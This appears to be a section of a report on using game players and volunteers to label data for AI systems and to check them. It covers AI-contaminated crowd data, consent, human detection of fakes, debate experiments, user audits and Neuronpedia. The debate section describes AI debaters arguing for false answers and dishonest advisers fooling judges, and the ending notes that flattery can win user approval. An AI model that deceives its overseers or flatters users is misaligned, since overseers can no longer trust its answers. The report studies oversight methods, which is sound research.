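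Even a simple correction for who plays, such as weighting players by age or country, requires personal information that many games don't collect. Borderlands Science recorded only what people did in the game, which protected their privacy but made this weighting impossible. That didn't matter much for aligning DNA, but a game about values would have to ask players about themselves, and some would refuse or lie.

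### Are the participants still human?

Weighting also assumes that a person gave each answer. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption with paid participants who write text. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. In 2025, Xu and Malkin found far more AI use on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. They looked for people who copied questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI.

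*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a figure for Prolific close to their 8%. In three studies with 928 participants, about 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, judging by their keystrokes. This is well above the 1% that Sehgal and colleagues found, but it includes any outside help, while the 1% covers only ChatGPT.

AI use may also change the opinions researchers record. The people Xu and Malkin flagged were more comfortable than other respondents with drones capturing their image in private places, such as bedrooms, and less likely to want strict rules for the data. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether a chatbot chose these answers or people clicked carelessly. Either way, keeping the answers in the results would make the public seem less concerned about privacy.

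Simple measures to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged none of them, compared with four of the 50 they had not asked. The groups are too small to show that the request worked. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Another 14% left no record of their keystrokes, which suggests they had tampered with the page.

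None of these studies covers preference judgements, where AI use would be harder to detect. An annotator could paste two replies into a chatbot and click on whichever one it rates higher, leaving no text to analyse. The reward model would then learn to predict the chatbot's choices. Test questions with known answers would not reliably catch this, because a chatbot can often answer them correctly.

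The measurements also predate widely available AI agents that can operate a web browser. Xu and Malkin later tried several such agents on surveys. The agents often said they were AI and refused to answer questions meant for people, but a developer can't count on every agent to do so.

People who play for fun have less reason than paid workers to use AI for the task, but volunteers' data can still contain AI's mistakes. In July 2026, scientists warned in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* about AI-made and AI-altered pictures on wildlife websites. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* describes a photograph on iNaturalist, a site where people record the animals and plants they see. It appeared to show a red-winged blackbird, a North American species, in central Brazil. The photographer had seen an epaulet oriole, which is common there, and had asked an AI tool to make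 the picture "look better". The tool added features of a red-winged blackbird.

The scientists warned of hundreds of fake images, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. Nobody knows how many there are in total, because moderators may miss many of them. Hawking (2026), in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*, points out that the damage could spread, because birdwatchers use AI apps to identify what they see. If those apps learn from false records, they will lead people to make more of them.

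The blackbird case weakens Santy and colleagues' argument that people don't take shortcuts in a hobby they enjoy. The photographer wasn't paid and apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but still submitted false data. Enjoyment removes one motive for using AI, but people can have others, such as wanting a nicer picture or a higher place on a leaderboard.

Players' use of AI matters more for some tasks than others. A successful attack on a chatbot shows the developer a real weakness even if the player found it with AI, but a player who uses AI to answer a question about values doesn't give the developer the human view it wanted.

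### Consent and unpaid work

Players can enjoy a game without knowing how their data will be used. Borderlands Science informed its players better than many commercial games do. The puzzles were optional, and before the first one players watched a video that explained where the puzzle data came from and how their solutions would help research. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues later published the solutions, replacing players' identities with random codes because players had not consented to the sharing of their personal information.

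However, once data is public, anyone can use it for a new purpose. A notice written before launch can describe only the uses the organisers have thought of. Schrier notes that many people skip privacy notices even when they care how others use their data. She also cites a study in which most participants did not want organisers to share their citizen science data with a company or sell it to one. An AI developer should therefore not treat willingness to help scientists as consent to train a commercial model.

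Pokémon Go shows how the purpose of players' data can change. Players go outdoors to catch imaginary creatures at real places. The game's developer, Niantic, later offered them in-game rewards for filming landmarks with their phones. In November 2024, Niantic announced that it was using such scans to build an AI model of the physical world, which could help machines navigate. Niantic said that scanning was optional and that simply walking around while playing did not train the model. Still, players who filmed landmarks years earlier could hardly have foreseen this use.

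People have much less choice with reCAPTCHA, a compulsory test on websites. The early version showed two words. The system already had the answer for one and used it to check that the visitor was human. The other came from a scanned book or newspaper that software could not read, so visitors were transcribing it for free. After Google bought the service in 2009, it also used people's answers to read house numbers in street photographs and to train image-recognition software. A woman in Massachusetts sued Google in 2015, arguing that it had obtained her labour by deception. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year.

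A few seconds of typing takes little from one person, but the total across many people can be valuable. Sauermann and Franzoni estimated that volunteers in their seven projects gave 129,540 hours of work in six months. At $12 an hour, that work would have cost about $1.55 million. Buying the same classifications on Mechanical Turk would have cost almost exactly as much.

Most of that value came from a small share of people. If the top 10% did 79% of the work, they contributed about $120 worth each on average, while everyone else averaged less than $4. Paying every visitor would be a lot of trouble for little benefit. Giving nothing to someone who plays almost every day for a year is harder to justify, especially if a company profits from the results.

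Players' consent would mean more if a developer told them which company will use their data and whether that company will train a model on it. Schrier also reports a proposal to let volunteers hide, change or delete their contributions. Players need the chance to withdraw before training begins, because removing an answer's influence from a finished model is much harder than deleting the answer from a dataset. If the developer later finds a new use for the data, it should ask for their consent again.

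## Tests of whether players can check AI systems

Players who agree to check AI systems are useful only if they can tell when something is wrong. They might have to spot machine-made or false content, judge which of two arguments is right, or report harm that comes up in ordinary use. Public games have often tested whether players can spot fakes. Most research on judging arguments has used recruited judges, and most reports of everyday harm come from people who weren't playing a game.

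### Spotting what a machine made

The largest guessing game was Human or Not, which AI21 Labs put online in 2023. Each player chatted with a stranger for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a person or a chatbot. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played in the first month. They guessed right in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a bot. The designers had given the bots invented life stories, slang, typing delays and spelling mistakes. Many players took a spelling mistake as a sign of a human, and in chats where someone commented on spelling, players identified the bot only 55% of the time. Some people also pretended to be bots, which made guessing harder.

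*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) set a task closer to finding a fault. University students read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to stop where a language model had taken over from the human author. They chose the exact sentence 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They earned five points for the right sentence, one point less for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping early. Some students realised they could wait for the last sentence every time, which earns about 1.5 points a round. That is not far below the players' average of 2.08 after the researchers removed suspicious answers.

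These earlier results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) made the test harder for the machine by having it compete with a real person for the judge's vote, and reported that GPT-4.5 passed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested the expectation that Finnish language and culture would expose a model. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the judges could tell the model from a person.

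Results for pictures and recordings vary more, partly because organisers chose material of different difficulty. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes Detect Fakes, a public website that showed photographs alongside the most realistic AI images its researchers could make. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Real or Not quiz, which mixed obvious and convincing fakes. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used only difficult cases. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used faces, and *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used voices. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), student volunteers watched silent five-second videos of people speaking, some of which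 were made by seven recent video generators.

| Material | Published | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect Fakes images, main phase | 2025 | 37,568 | about 75% |
| Real or Not images | 2025 | about 12,500 | 62% |
| Deliberately difficult images | 2025 | 165 | 54% |
| Portraits | 2026 | 1,664 | 85% |
| Speech | 2026 | 1,768 | 69% |
| Videos from recent generators | 2026 | about 118 | 64% |

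The video result is the most worrying for relying on players to spot fakes. The students recognised 76% of the real videos but only 53% of the new fakes, although they caught 70–75% of the fakes in two other collections. They caught just 25% of the videos from one generator. They also called 24% of real videos fake, so they apparently couldn't distinguish that generator's videos from real footage.

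### Skill, practice and suspicion

Some people are much better at this than others. In Kim and Kim's test, accuracy fell with age, and fell faster among phone users than computer users. On Detect Fakes, 34% of people who judged at least ten images got nine or more of the first ten right. Luck explains much of that figure, because if everyone had a 75% chance of judging each image correctly, 24% would get nine or more right. The rest suggests real differences in skill, but an organiser who picked experts based on ten answers would mostly be picking lucky players.

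Feedback helps people detect AI output, at least in text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and a randomly chosen group learned the right answer after each pair. That group got better at the task and at judging their own ability, while those without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Dugan and colleagues compared two university classes. One received a fixed amount of extra credit for playing, and the other received credit based on points scored, along with a guide to spotting machine text. Only the second class improved, but the improvement could have come from the guide, the reward or both.

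Players soon stop improving with practice. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, and they did not improve further after about 20. Part of this gain may reflect weaker players leaving. Pavão's users hardly improved with repetition. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), however, describes a classroom game in which pupils found the AI player more quickly on the second day.

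Recruiting people with the right experience may work better than training them. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users were good at recognising AI text without training or feedback. People who rarely used chatbots did badly and overestimated their ability.

People are also becoming more suspicious of things that are real. Müller and Choong repeated a listening game from 2021 with newer fakes. The share of fakes that players caught barely changed, from 73% to 71%, but the share of real recordings they recognised fell from 73% to 64%. Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI discuss whether pictures and videos are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) compared the group's verdict with the known answer for 285 posts and found it right 72% of the time. The group wrongly called 55 of 166 real items AI-made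 and missed 24 of 119 fakes. It became more likely to reject real items over the year.

Such suspicion creates a lot of unnecessary checking when fakes are rare. If one recording in 100 were fake, listeners like Müller and Choong's would flag about 0.7 fakes and 36 real recordings in every 100. Only 2% of the flagged recordings would be fake, and someone would have to check all of them.

Detection games also measure whether players can tell that a machine wrote a text, which an AI developer seldom needs to ask them. The developer already knows that its chatbot wrote a reply and wants to know whether the reply is false or harmful. A machine-written answer can be true, and a player who recognizes one by its polished style may still miss that it gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

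### Judging a debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits to test whether a debate between two AI systems could help a judge who sees less than they do. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels. The judge, a third program, saw only the revealed pixels. It identified 59% of the digits from six random pixels and 89% from six that the debaters had chosen. The debaters could not invent pixels, and the honest one could choose pixels that fitted only the true digit.

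Irving and colleagues also made a version for three people. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in front of a judge who couldn't see it. An honest player might point to a spot and call it a cat's green eye. The liar then had to call it something else, such as grass, which implied that the area around it was green too. The honest player could challenge each new lie until the dispute narrowed to a single pixel, then reveal that pixel to the judge.

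The same approach could make a long calculation easier to check. Suppose an answer takes 1,024 steps and one debater says it contains a mistake. In each round, the debaters identify which half of the remaining steps they disagree about. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it without following the rest. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains, the original theory assumes that both debaters play as well as possible. Under that assumption, a judge limited to fairly quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time.

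Human judges have had mixed results. In experiments in 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) then tested questions about a story that the debaters could read and quote but the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Dishonest human advisers fooled them 40% of the time. When AI models took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% of the time after talking to a single adviser, partly because the models of the time were poor at finding useful quotations.

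Stronger models did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), which used a similar hidden text. Human judges were right 88% of the time with an AI debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. But most readers could have answered these questions by reading the story. The experiments therefore tested whether debate can help judges who lack a text, which is easier than helping judges who lack expertise.

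Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to testing expertise. They recruited people through Prolific and asked them to choose between two claims about little-known technologies. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. In a separate group that had a single adviser instead, accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The improvement within the debate group is the stronger evidence.

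When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote of judges who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident judges produced the best result, 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing. This is convenient for a game, because collecting separate votes is much easier than arranging discussions.

Most of these judges were recruited for the experiments, and nobody appears to have tested debate on a large scale with people playing for fun. Recruits read the arguments because it was their job, but players might skip to the vote or reward the funnier debater. Even among committed judges, skill varied widely. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, so a game might work best if it found such people and gave them more debates to judge.

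### Reports from ordinary users

People also find faults in AI systems without setting out to look for them. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and posted test pictures to compare results. Shen and colleagues (2021) call it *everyday algorithm auditing* when people detect and investigate such faults as they use a product. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) describes how video makers investigated why YouTube was removing advertising from LGBTQ content, and how small businesses looked into whether the review site Yelp treated them worse if they didn't advertise there.

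*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) points out that users can find problems experts miss, because some harms arise only in particular circumstances or only certain people recognise them as harms. Users also have many more conversations than experts can try. If a chatbot makes a certain mistake in one conversation in 10,000, experts who try 1,000 have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million ordinary conversations would produce about 100 examples.

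These reports don't show how common a fault is, because people share striking failures and rarely mention the times a system worked. Twitter had to run its own systematic test to measure the cropping bias, and found a small bias in the direction users had reported. A developer can treat users' examples as leads and then measure the fault on a proper sample.

In 2021, Twitter offered prizes for finding further harms in the cropping system, a "bias bounty" modeled on the bug bounties that companies pay for security flaws. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated variations of faces and showed that the system favored slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned ones. Shen and colleagues note that entrants drew on what ordinary users had already noticed, but that a bounty depends heavily on people with technical skills. They suggest asking the public for observations first, then having specialists follow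 them up. They also warn that prizes could cause crowding out, although they did not test this.

### Explaining parts of a neural network

In 2023, Neuronpedia turned a more technical kind of checking into a game. A language model contains many small computing units, called neurons, and researchers want to know what each responds to. Players read pieces of text that strongly activated a neuron and described the pattern. They could also check one another's explanations. The game had levels, a leaderboard and an in-game shop.

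The game scored explanations of neurons with a method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to both write and score explanations. A model is given an explanation and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each word in a text. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's real responses, the higher the score.

Players wrote more than 3,000 explanations during the trial period, and over half scored higher than GPT-4's. This was an achievement for amateurs, but GPT-4 set a low standard. OpenAI had reported that most of its automated explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and that changing the neurons had little of the effect the explanations implied.

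The scoring also had a fault seen in Foldit. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, as in "black cat", the game could give more points for the vague answer "the word 'cat'" than for the correct one. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so there is no single pattern to find. Comments on Neuronpedia show players getting stuck. One called a neuron "a mess", and another suggested that it needed two explanations.

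EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later judged that language models' explanations were similar to people's. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million features, patterns of activity that are often easier to interpret than single neurons, would cost $1,300 with an open model. At two minutes per feature, players would need 50,000 hours to do the same job. Neuronpedia is now a research site that relies mainly on automated explanations. Players could still check a sample of them, but this would help only if they caught mistakes that the automatic scoring misses.

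### When the model knows more than the player

Neuronpedia illustrates the main objection to amateur oversight: a model may already do the checking better. Models can gain this advantage within weeks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same portrait test as people. The best models in June 2026 only matched adults in their 20s and 30s. In July, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their 20s. The models Carro and colleagues used as judges had a similar advantage. When no false belief had been induced in them, the leading models chose the right claim about 85–93% of the time before reading any debate, well above people's accuracy after reading one.

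A high score doesn't make a model a reliable checker on its own. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait but also called 23% of the real photographs fake, whereas people made both kinds of mistake about equally often. When Kim and colleagues changed the labelled examples shown to models before the test, about a quarter of the models' verdicts changed at least once, although some of this was random variation. Shykula and colleagues found that nine specialised video detectors, all trained on older fakes, did little better than chance on new ones. Training one of them on videos from a newer generator improved its results, so it had lacked recent examples more than human judgement.

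Players who are worse than a model at finding errors can still help if they make different mistakes. Suppose the model misses 10% of the errors in a set of replies and players miss 40%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors escape both. If the players miss everything the model misses, 10% still escape and the players add nothing. Using both also produces more false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 5% of good replies and players flag 30%, and these mistakes are unrelated, about a third of the good replies will need a second look. An organiser should therefore measure what players catch after the model has finished, not how well they do alone.

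Amateur players are most likely to judge an AI system's answer correctly when checking it is much easier than producing it. They can confirm that a quotation appears in a document, that a program does what they asked or that a travel plan includes a train on the right day. Players can do this without knowing as much as the system, though software can do much of it too. A debate may help a judge with harder questions if it ends in a fact that the judge can check.

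Players have no such shortcut when every step needs expertise. A convincing medical argument may rest on a study that doesn't apply to the patient, and players who don't know the field won't discover this by reading carefully or taking a vote. The same goes for a realistic video with no visible fault. Players could trace where it came from instead of looking for visual faults, but few do so unprompted. On r/RealOrAI, only 4% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned the source of the picture or video.

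A model's greater knowledge matters least when the developer wants to know about the player's own experience. A model can predict whether instructions will confuse a beginner or a joke will offend someone, but the person concerned can report what happened. Users are therefore good at reporting confusion, offense and inconvenience, but less reliable about whether advice was good for them, because flattery can win their approval.
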